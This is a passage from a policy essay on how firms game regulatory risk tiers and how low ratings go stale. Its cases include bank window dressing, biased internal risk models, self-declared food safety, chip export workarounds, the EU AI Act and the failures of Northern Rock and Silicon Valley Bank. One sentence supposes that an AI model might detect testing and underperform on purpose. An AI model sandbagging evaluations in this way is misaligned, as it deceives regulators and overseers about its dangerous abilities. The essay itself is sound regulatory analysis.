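Wang and colleagues would prefer regulators to focus on how people use AI. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and each use has its own dangers and often its own body of law. A rule for the model has to leave out most of these details and rely mainly on technical properties such as size and compute. They argue that such rules cover many uses but have little substance. An employment regulator examining a hiring tool, by contrast, can ask who was rejected and why. Telephone makers also aren't normally held liable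 for crimes that people plan by phone.

This argument is persuasive for harms that occur within a regulated activity, where a regulator can find the employer or the bank and fine it. It is much less persuasive for a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. The attack is already illegal, and another rule about permitted uses would not deter someone who ignores the first. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The developer is the only party regulators can reach before the harm, and they can do so only through a rule about the model or the company.

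Wang and colleagues accept much of this, so the dispute is narrower than their preference for rules about uses suggests. They would allow rules based on technical properties as a last resort, when rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question. The risk must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet for catastrophic misuse. The other two are harder, because regulators turn to compute when they don't yet know how plausible the danger is or how much harm a rule would prevent. If "plausible" required a test demonstrating the danger in the model itself, the conditions would rule out compute thresholds before the model exists, which is when thresholds are most useful. If evidence from earlier models were enough, a compute threshold could meet the conditions, provided its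 duties were light enough to justify imposing them on the harmless models it would also catch.

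## How firms game risk tiers

A company just above a regulatory threshold can sometimes reach a lighter tier by changing very little. It might alter the activity that the regulator measures, the method of measuring it, or the label that decides which rules apply. This is gaming if the company does it to get the lighter tier. Much gaming is legal, and some of it is useful, as when a factory cuts its emissions to avoid needing a permit. The tiers stop working when gaming reduces a company's duties without reducing its risk.

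### The incentive at a threshold

The incentive to game risk tiers is clear in the rules for the world's largest banks, which set both the threshold and the duty in numbers. In 2011 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, developed a score for how much damage a bank's failure could do. The score is a weighted average of the bank's share of world banking activity across a dozen indicators, in hundredths of a percent. According to Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, a bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement jumps to 1.5% at a score of 230 and jumps again at higher thresholds.

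Suppose a bank has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 235. Lowering its score to 229 would reduce the capital it needs by €2.5 billion. If capital costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing, that saves €125 million a year. Suppose also that each point off the score costs €4 million in lost business. The bank gives up €24 million to lower its score by six points and comes out €101 million ahead. A bank with a score of 290 would have to give up €244 million for the same saving, so it doesn't lower its score.

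A firm gains by adjusting whenever d × k < J, where d is its distance from the threshold, k is the cost of moving one unit, and J is the amount it saves in the lighter tier. In the example, every bank with a score from 230 to 260 has a reason to move. Making the upper tier stricter increases J, so more firms would gain from escaping that tier. For a small company, J could be the first-year cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

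### Banks that rated their own loans

Early international rules put bank loans into a few broad categories with a fixed capital charge for each, so a loan to a shaky company needed no more capital than a loan to a solid one. The Basel II agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and set the capital accordingly. This matched the capital requirement to the risk much more closely than any set of tiers could, but it also meant that a bank saved money by reporting less risk.

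In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) checked banks' risk estimates by comparing those that different banks made for the same company. German supervisors approved each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, a bank reported estimates for both approved and unapproved portfolios, but the estimates determined its capital requirement only for the approved ones. A company that borrowed from two banks might have one loan of each kind. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default, but only one could lower its capital requirement by reporting a low estimate.

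Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 adopted the new approach. For the same company in the same year, estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital than when they didn't, which reduced the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates looked even worse when Behn and colleagues compared them with the defaults that followed.

| Chance of default the bank reported | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the bank's estimates | The same, using actual default rates |
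|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In the first group, banks reported an average chance of default of 0.06%, while 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. With accurate estimates across all four groups, the rules would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

A recession wouldn't explain the whole pattern, though it could make any forecast look too optimistic. The errors were largest for the safest-looking loans, where a low estimate reduces required capital most. Banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks did for the same borrower. Loans under the banks' own models also carried higher interest rates than the others, which suggests the banks knew about the risk when they priced the loans.

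Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The bias came in with new loans. Estimates for existing borrowers barely changed when their loans moved to the new system, and a sudden drop would have alerted supervisors. With a new loan, a loan officer can leave doubts about a company's management out of the rating, for example, and nobody outside the bank will notice. A bias concentrated in new loans doesn't fit well with another possible explanation, that banks got their most optimistic models approved first. Supervisors had little hope of spotting the bias, since many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

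American evidence supports the same conclusion. Several banks often share one large loan, and those using or preparing to use their own risk models each report a separate risk estimate for it. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates with the median for the same loan between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates of the probability of default averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

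This comparison can't show which bank was right, since the one with the lowest risk estimates might have been the most accurate. But banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates, and the same bank reported lower ones when its own capital ratio was lower. The link was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about which outsiders have more information. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. This pattern would result from banks trying to save capital, but not from optimism about the economy.

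### Shrinking before the count

A bank can also lower its score while reporting accurately, by changing its business before the figures are taken. Ten of the 12 indicators in the Basel Committee's score used figures from the last day of the bank's financial year, so a bank could shrink in December and grow again in January. Bankers and regulators call this window dressing.

Garcia and colleagues reconstructed the scores of large EU banks for every quarter from 2014 to 2020. At year-end, scores fell by about 5 points on average across all 166 banks, but by nearly 20 among the systemically important ones and by more than 70 at some of them. Without these dips, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements in at least one year. Three would have joined the list of systemically important banks, and the other ten would have moved up a step. The 13 banks saved an estimated €31 billion in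 capital a year. In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, Pliszka and Schlam also found that systemically important banks cut their exposures at year-end, and then expanded again, about twice as strongly as other large banks. The effect was larger for banks close to a threshold.

Banks have other reasons to shrink in December. Some levies and taxes depend on year-end figures, and customers may want to hold more cash. *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) separated these causes by comparing banks near a threshold with banks further away, using data on 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved much alike until the extra capital requirements began in 2016, after which the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) significantly more.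 The capital rules accounted for about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or roughly €30 trillion in face value. The results for repos, a form of short-term secured borrowing, were less certain.

The IIF (2024), a trade association for banks, replied that the chance of gaming the scores was remote, because a score depends on what other banks do and no single indicator affects it much. No bank's share would change if every bank shrank by the same proportion, but the systemically important banks shrank more than the others. Garcia and colleagues' results also held when they assumed widespread window dressing by the banks they couldn't observe.

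Farms and factories respond to size thresholds too. American water pollution rules are strictest for pig farms with at least 2,500 large pigs. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found evidence that farmers avoided the rules by keeping their herds just below the threshold. A farm with 2,400 pigs produces nearly as much manure as one with 2,500, so the public gains little from the difference.

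Reporting thresholds create an additional problem, because a plant that drops below one also disappears from the data. American plants must report releases of a toxic chemical only if they handle more than a set amount of it. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that plants dropping below the threshold could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts during the 1990s. Some of those plants had presumably started using less of the chemical, but a regulator looking at the totals could not tell how much pollution had stopped and how much had gone unreported.

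Staying below a threshold can also be a fair exchange. An American plant that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year can avoid the permit for major sources by accepting a binding limit below 100 tons. If inspectors enforce the limit, this reduces the plant's paperwork while keeping the air cleaner for its neighbours.

### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

In the United States, a 1958 law requires government approval for food additives but exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, such as vinegar. A manufacturer can decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies for the exemption. Under rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in 2016, it doesn't have to notify the agency.

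Many companies notify the FDA anyway. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined who had judged the ingredient safe in 451 such notices from 1997 to 2012.

| Who judged the ingredient safe | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer | 13.3% |
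| An expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants | 64.3% |
| A standing panel chosen by an independent body | 0% |

Of the 290 panels, 225 also included at least one of the ten busiest experts. None of this shows that any judgement was wrong, and an expert paid by a company may still be careful. But the sample contains only ingredients that companies chose to report to the FDA, and nobody can do the same study of the ones they didn't report.

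Tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree, shows how long such a label can go unexamined. In 2022 the American company Daily Harvest used it in a lentil dish, and the FDA received reports of almost 400 illnesses and more than 130 hospital stays. Daily Harvest withdrew the dish and named tara flour as the likely cause, though the FDA did not establish this. The government first examined whether the flour belonged in the exempt category after people had already eaten it. In 2024 the FDA announced that tara flour did not meet the standard for general recognition of safety and was an unapproved additive.

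In March 2025 the US health secretary told the FDA to explore ending self-declaration, and the agency planned a rule that year to make notices compulsory. Compulsory notices would give the FDA its first list of what is in the food supply, but would not change who picks the experts.

### What AI developers have done and what they might do

The best-documented case of threshold gaming in AI concerns chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 chip. Within weeks, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had similar computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia did this openly and legally. A year later, the government replaced the data-rate test with one based on computing performance, which covered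 the A800.

Another case is Meta's April 2025 entry in a chatbot ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, not the version it released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. Meta wanted a high score, whereas a developer seeking a lighter tier would want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Selective reporting distorts scores in either direction. If a test's scores vary around a true value of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of ten runs will average about 42, so a regulator needs to see every run.

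Neither case involved a legal tier for AI systems or models. Warnings that developers will game those tiers are predictions, although the incentives make them plausible. Gaming is most likely with the Article 6(3) exemptions from the AI Act's high-risk class, because the provider decides whether its system qualifies. Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who argue that providers largely certify themselves and that lobbying made these exemptions broad. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so no provider has had the chance to avoid them.

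Developers who design and score their own capability evaluations have the same kind of discretion as the German banks. Levy and Perl also cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after small changes in phrasing. Two honest testers could therefore reach different results. A developer could favor the result it preferred without inventing data, by being less eager to look further once it had a convenient answer, and its staff might not notice they were doing this.

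Training compute leaves less room for judgement, but the law still has to define which operations count. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, is the hardest case. Suppose the larger model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the smaller one took 6 × 10²⁴, including the work of producing those outputs. The smaller model is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk if only the second figure counts, but far above it if the larger model's training is included, which brings the total to 5.6 × 10²⁵.

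Neither count is obviously right. The smaller model inherits some of the larger one's abilities without most of the cost, but counting everything would put a modest model designed for phones in the heavy tier. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. It added a second threshold, under which a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Most developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, so a distilled model below a threshold is weak evidence that its developer was trying to avoid the stricter rules.

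### Counter-measures and their record

Averaging is the usual remedy for window dressing and has the best record. Garcia and colleagues describe an earlier study which found that a move towards quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios by American banks in the 1970s and 1980s. More recently, EU banks could calculate their leverage ratio, a limit on bank borrowing, from the last day of the quarter, while some other countries required daily averages. According to research that Naylor and colleagues summarise, EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

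Regulators are now applying this remedy to the systemic importance score. The Basel Committee published final amendments against window dressing on 16 October 2026 (Bank for International Settlements, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). In the United States, the Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 to replace several single-date measures with averages. Its head of supervision told Congress on 1 December that it expected to finish its rules soon (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

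The industry objects mainly to cost and scope. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial trade associations, point out that the Basel Committee's own study covered only derivatives and repos, and argue that this does not justify averaging every indicator. Their complaint about the study is reasonable, but a bank that can no longer shrink its derivatives for a day would have more reason to shrink something else. ISDA, SIFMA and IIF asked the Federal Reserve for monthly instead of daily averages of derivatives, because contracts build up temporarily before banks cancel offsetting ones.

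Averaging over time would do little for training compute, AI's main proxy for risk. Training compute is a running total that never falls, so a developer couldn't make it look smaller on a particular day. Averaging would be more useful for a measure that can rise and fall, such as the number of business users.

The American proposal would also make the jumps between tiers smaller. The bank in the earlier example saved €125 million a year because cutting its score by six points moved it across a line. If the extra capital instead rose evenly, by 0.005 percentage points for each point of the score, the same cut would save only €7.5 million a year and still cost €24 million, so the bank would have no reason to shrink. This works for capital because a regulator can require slightly more of it. Many AI duties are harder to divide, since a developer either submits to an outside test or doesn't.

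The Basel Committee's output floor limits how far a bank's internal models can reduce its capital requirements. Once fully in force, the floor will stop a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank will have to use €72.5 billion. The EU is introducing the floor gradually and set it at 55% for 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. The floor's great advantage is that supervisors don't have to prove that an estimate is biased, but banks whose loans really are very safe have to hold the extra capital too.

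AI law could set a similar floor by letting a developer's own evaluations remove some duties but never all. For example, developers might have to secure the weights of every model above a compute threshold and report incidents, whatever their tests found. A developer would then gain less from a favorable test result.

Counting related activities together prevents firms from splitting one large project into several small ones. Ireland once exempted peat extraction below 50 hectares from environmental assessment. Extraction had become industrial and was destroying bogs, yet no peat project had been assessed. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country can't set such thresholds by size alone if developers can avoid assessment by splitting their projects. The Commission's draft guidelines on linked AI programs and California's revenue test already apply the same principle. But the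 rule helps only if the regulator finds out that the activities are related.

Like the food panels, outside audits can fail because the company being checked often chooses and pays the checker. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the existing system, plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

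This is strong evidence for changing who selects and pays auditors, but the remedy also included rechecks, in which a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings. An AI auditor's conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder to recheck, because a second team that finds the ability may simply have used better methods.

Article 80 of the AI Act sets out a procedure for dealing with false exemptions. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If the system does turn out to be high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a deadline or face a fine. A provider that misclassified the system to circumvent the rules faces a fine even if it meets the deadline. Authorities can start their search for false exemptions with the register of exempted systems.

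Whether this deters anyone depends on the chance of a fine as well as its size. Suppose misclassifying a system saves a company €250,000 and the fine would be €1 million. The company loses by cheating only if the chance of being caught and fined is above 25%. Article 80 itself imposes no fine on a company that misclassified its system but then complies on time, unless the authority can prove that the company meant to circumvent the law. Without that proof, the company might pay little more than the compliance costs it had put off. Article 80 has no enforcement record yet, and its effect may depend heavily on what authorities can prove about intent.

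### Why unknown risk makes gaming harder to prove

Researchers could catch the German banks because borrowers default often enough to count. Suppose a bank reports a 0.06% chance of default within a year for each of 10,000 loans. If the bank is right, about six borrowers will default that year. If the true chance is 0.53%, about 53 will. A bad year might explain some of that gap, but a supervisor can compare the bank with others and check again the next year.

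Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1%. The chance of seeing no catastrophe after ten such models would be 99% at the developer's rate and 90% at the true rate. These figures are so close that ten releases without a catastrophe are almost no evidence of whether the developer's estimates are honest. A bank regulator can compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower, but an AI regulator has no second estimate unless it pays for independent tests.

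A regulator could look for signs of avoidance instead, such as an unusual number of models just below a compute threshold. Naylor and colleagues established a motive in roughly this way, but they had data on 70 banks over 13 years, with a rule change partway through. Only a few dozen models have come near the EU's threshold, and developers below it don't have to report their compute. A small cluster might reflect a common budget or the size of a popular data centre.

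A developer whose tests missed a dangerous ability can also say that nobody knew how to bring it out, which will often be true. Or the model might have detected that it was being tested and underperformed. To show that the developer gamed the result, a regulator would have to show what a reasonable test would have found, and there may be no agreed test for a new kind of danger.

What a company says and does for other purposes can help regulators detect understated risk. The German banks' interest rates revealed the risks they had understated, because a bank loses money if it charges too little for the risk it takes. AI regulators could compare a developer's account of its model's hacking ability with its sales material, its advice to investors and the security it pays for. If a developer advertises a model as an expert at finding software flaws but tells the regulator that the model has no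 serious hacking ability, the regulator has good reason to run its own tests.

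## How a low rating persists after the risk has grown

A rating can also become wrong without any gaming, because the risk can change after the regulator measures it. A bank may double in size, a restaurant may hire a careless cook, or a programmer may build a tool that gives an old AI model new abilities. Regulators who can't adapt to such changes "apply yesterday's controls to today's problems", as Black and Baldwin put it.

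Risk-based regulation makes an outdated low rating harder to correct because the rating also determines how closely the regulator monitors the system. A system with a low rating gets few inspections, so the regulator gathers little evidence that the risk has grown, and the rating stays low.

Suppose two factories are equally dangerous, and any inspection of either has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault. The regulator rates one as high-risk and inspects it every six months, and rates the other as low-risk and inspects it every three years. Over three years, inspectors have a 47% chance of finding at least one serious fault at the high-rated factory, but only a 10% chance at the low-rated one. If the next rating depends on the faults found, the low-rated factory will probably still be inspected only every three years. The records would seem to confirm the original ratings even if the regulator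 had assigned them at random.

More inspections don't help if inspectors are looking for the wrong thing. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, point out that a risk nobody recognises never reaches the regulator's agenda. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators widely believed that they only had to check the stability of individual banks, and missed the danger in the connections between them.

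### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that grew quickly by borrowing from financial markets instead of relying on savers. In August 2007 those markets dried up, and in September the Bank of England had to provide emergency support. Long queues formed outside the branches. The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* calls this the first bank run in the United Kingdom since Victorian times.

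The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised Northern Rock, had last reviewed the bank fully in February 2006. According to Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008), the supervisory team proposed another review after two years, but managers chose three. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) describes the three-year interval as the lightest regime available. The FSA's chief executive later told members of parliament that it had wrongly thought the bank was very unlikely to get into trouble (Professional Adviser's *FSA criticised over Northern Rock crisis*).

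In March 2008 the FSA published a summary of its internal auditors' findings, which show how little evidence it had collected under that rating. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) calls the findings "a catalogue of basic errors". After February 2006 supervisors held only one set of meetings with Northern Rock's management, on 30 April 2007. The auditors found agendas for five of those meetings but a typed record of only part of one.

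The supervisors also missed the risk in how the bank funded itself. The FSA didn't require them to analyse a bank's finances and strategy in depth. Pollock reports that the auditors thought such an analysis might have revealed Northern Rock's plan to grow aggressively on market funding. When the business became riskier in 2006 and 2007, the team recorded none of the new risks in the FSA's database, where they might have prompted senior staff to ask questions. Meanwhile, the department responsible for big banks had lost 20 staff in four years. The auditors worried that it no longer had time for basic work such as checking liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time.

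A two-year interval between full reviews would not have helped any more than the three-year interval that critics concentrated on. The run came 19 months after the last full review, and the next would have been due in February 2008. A yearly review, which the auditors recommended for high-impact firms, would have taken place seven months before the run, but it would have found the problem only if supervisors had examined the bank's funding. In *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA accepted that its supervision had been inadequate, but considered it impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

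### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, grew from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they asked to withdraw $42 billion. They requested another $100 billion for the next day, and California closed the bank.

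The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, assigns its supervisors mainly by a bank's size. At the start of 2018, banks with more than $50 billion in assets received closer supervision, and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had begun discussing its move to that level with its examiners. Congress then raised the thresholds for stricter rules, and the Fed raised its own threshold for closer supervision to $100 billion. The change delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Fed's April 2023 review.

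The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) shows how the feedback loop worked in the lighter tier. For 2019, a statistical tool recommended that examiners spend 3,920 hours on the bank's lending and 50 on its liquidity. The Fed had designed the tool for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and had never tested it on larger regional banks because there were too few of them.

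Examiners spent more time on SVB than the tool recommended, but their total hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020 while the bank's assets rose from almost $70 billion to $113 billion. When the pandemic began, the Fed judged SVB low-risk because its customers were mostly technology and investment firms, not hotels or restaurants. Examiners then cancelled five planned examinations. In May 2021 they still gave the bank's liquidity the best possible rating.

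The Fed was also slow to move SVB into the stricter category. The category depended on a bank's average assets over four quarters. Averaging is the usual remedy for window dressing, but here it added to the delay. SVB's assets first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020, but the average did not until June 2021. The new supervisory team was not fully staffed until August 2022, and by then the bank had roughly doubled in size. Some of the stricter rules also had long transition periods, and SVB would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024.

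The old rating also influenced the new team. In late 2021 its examiners found basic weaknesses in how SVB managed liquidity and proposed a downgrade. But their colleagues had rated the bank only four months earlier, and supervisors postponed the decision by six months to gather more evidence. They downgraded the bank in August 2022. When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and its liquidity rating was still satisfactory. Supervisors rated the bank favourably before 2021 because they had too little evidence, but by 2022 they had plenty and were demanding more proof to change the rating than they had needed to keep it.

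### Whether lighter rules caused the failure

The 2023 review blamed SVB's managers, its supervisors and the lighter rules. It calculated that under the old rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concede that stricter requirements "may not have prevented" the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argued that the deregulation was largely unrelated to the collapse.

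Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, then commissioned another review from a consultancy, Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that internal staff had done the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. In their initial findings in September 2026, the new reviewers blamed a culture of risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation (Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*). Bowman said that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse (*Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure*, 2026).

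Senator Elizabeth Warren had already questioned the review's independence in a July letter to the Fed's inspector general (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She pointed out that two earlier government reviews had named deregulation as a contributing factor, that Bowman had voted for that deregulation, and that Starling had links to the official who led it. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary report as an assessment of three earlier reviews, so it is not yet much reason to change one's mind. Bowman has nevertheless cited the review in explaining a restructuring of Fed supervision (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*).

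Each side has a stronger case for some years than for others. Until mid-2021, the raised threshold determined which team supervised SVB and how demanding its standards were, so weak supervision was partly a result of the lighter rules. From late 2021, supervisors had the evidence and the power to act. SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022. The Federal Reserve says these failures violated one of its regulations, yet supervisors did not order an immediate remedy. This makes it doubtful that a breach of the older liquidity rule would have prompted them to act in time. But staff told the 2023 reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. One bank's failure is not enough evidence to determine how much each cause contributed.

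### How long a change goes unseen

Suppose a regulator reviews a firm every 36 months, and the firm's risk is equally likely to jump at any time between reviews. The regulator may notice the jump almost immediately or only after nearly 36 months, depending on how soon the next review falls. The average delay is 18 months, and two-thirds of jumps go unnoticed for more than a year.

This assumes that reviewers notice the change at the first review after it happens. If they have an independent probability q of noticing it at each review, and reviews are T months apart, the average delay is T × (1/q − 1/2) months.

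| Interval between reviews | Average delay if reviews catch every change | If they catch 80% | If they catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 36 months | 18 months | 27 months | 54 months |

A yearly review that misses half of all changes catches a change no sooner, on average, than a perfect review every three years. A regulator with a fixed budget may therefore do better with fewer, more thorough reviews, if the extra work greatly improves the chance of noticing a change.

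In late 2026, the leading AI developers often release new models within weeks or months of their previous ones. A developer that released one every two months would release nine during an 18-month delay. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the best score on its capability index would rise by 21 points in that time, more than the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

Each new AI model needs its own classification, so the law doesn't leave new models unclassified for 18 months. Delay matters more for models already in use, which can become more dangerous when somebody connects them to a new tool or discovers a better way to prompt them. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers normally update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. With updates every six months, an increase in risk would go undetected for an average of three months if the tests were perfect,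 or nine if each round of tests caught only half of the increases.

### Why re-rating works better for restaurants

Food hygiene inspectors in England also use the last rating to decide when to return. The interval depends on what a business makes, how many people it serves, how clean it is and how much the inspector trusts its managers.

| Category | Normal interval between inspections | Average delay before an inspector sees a change |
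|---|---|---|
| A (highest risk) | 6 months | 3 months |
| B | 12 months | 6 months |
| C | 18 months | 9 months |
| D | 24 months | 12 months |
| E (lowest risk) | 36 months, or other checks such as questionnaires | 18 months |

A café that starts storing raw chicken badly could keep its category D rating for up to two years. But an inspector who finds the problem can rescore the café and return much sooner. Customer complaints or reports of food poisoning can also bring an inspector early, and the fault is usually easy to recognise once the inspector looks in the fridge.

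Councils can also check whether the intervals are too long, because they inspect so many similar businesses. If a council visits 500 category D premises in a year and finds that 25 of them belong in a higher category, it can estimate that about 5% of such businesses have become riskier since their last visit, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If 5% is too many, it can shorten the interval. An AI regulator that retested five low-rated models and found no new dangers could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 45% of such models had become dangerous.

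The food system has the same feedback loop, however, when inspectors are scarce. After the pandemic, the Food Standards Agency told councils in its recovery plan to visit the riskiest businesses first, which left many businesses rated low-risk waiting longer. This was a sensible use of limited staff, but it meant councils would be slowest to discover mistakes in their lowest risk ratings.

### Low risks that add up

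Low-rated firms can together present more risk than high-rated ones, even when most of the ratings are correct. Suppose 50 high-risk firms each present 100 units of risk and 10,000 low-risk firms each present one unit. The low-risk firms together present 10,000 units, twice the high-risk total. Julia Black makes this point in *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, and says the difficulty is deciding how much to spend on such risks. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) covers the problem at greater length.

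Random inspection is a fairly cheap remedy. A regulator that visits 200 of 10,000 firms rated low-risk each year will reach any one firm only once in 50 years on average. But if 5% of the firms have become dangerous, it will find about ten of them each year and learn that its ratings are out of date. Themed inspections, which check for one problem at many firms, are better when the regulator suspects a specific problem. For example, if testers discover that a new tool gives one AI model a dangerous ability, they could try the tool on dozens of models in the light tier.

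Self-assessments and complaints cost even less, but they depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. They can help a regulator find more problems, but they don't replace random checks, which don't rely on reports from outside the regulator.

### What can trigger a new rating in AI law

Under the EU's AI Act, several events besides scheduled reviews can lead regulators to look at a system or model again, or impose new duties on the company that changed it.

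| Trigger | What sets it off | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A serious incident involving a high-risk system or a model with systemic risk | Incidents involving systems and models in lighter tiers |
| Substantial modification | An unplanned change to a system that affects its compliance or changes its intended purpose | New dangers from an unchanged system |
| Fine-tuning rule | Another company modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute | Cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards |
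| Commission designation | The Commission's own inquiry or an alert from its scientific panel | Models that neither has examined |
| Market surveillance | A national authority has reason to think that a system presents a risk | Dangers that nobody has noticed |

Incident reporting can reproduce the feedback loop. The Act requires reports about high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, so authorities receive less information about everything in the lighter tiers. California's law has the same gap because it requires reports only from developers of frontier models. The provider of a system wrongly placed in a lighter tier may not have to report a serious incident, even though that incident would be the best evidence of the mistake. The Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems also hasn't taken effect yet.

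The rules on modification deal better with changes that a company makes deliberately. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial, so a system can keep learning without a new assessment after every update. For general-purpose models, a provider's own further training adds to the compute total. If a provider trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and then used another 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, the model would cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the provider would have to notify the Commission.

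None of this helps when the model stays the same and its surroundings change. For example, somebody may publish software that lets an existing model carry out long cyberattacks, even if the provider has modified nothing. The Commission can still designate the model based on its capabilities, which makes designation the most useful trigger for correcting a low rating. But the Commission needs evidence first. Testing a random selection of models below the compute threshold every year would help provide it, and testers wouldn't need the developer's cooperation for models that anyone can download.

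National authorities can act on a system in any tier if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to them. If an authority confirms the problem, it can order the provider to fix the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The order works best when the provider still controls the system.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

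A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it, add safeguards or switch it off for every customer. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses that control. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it without an internet connection, and the developer cannot see how they use it.

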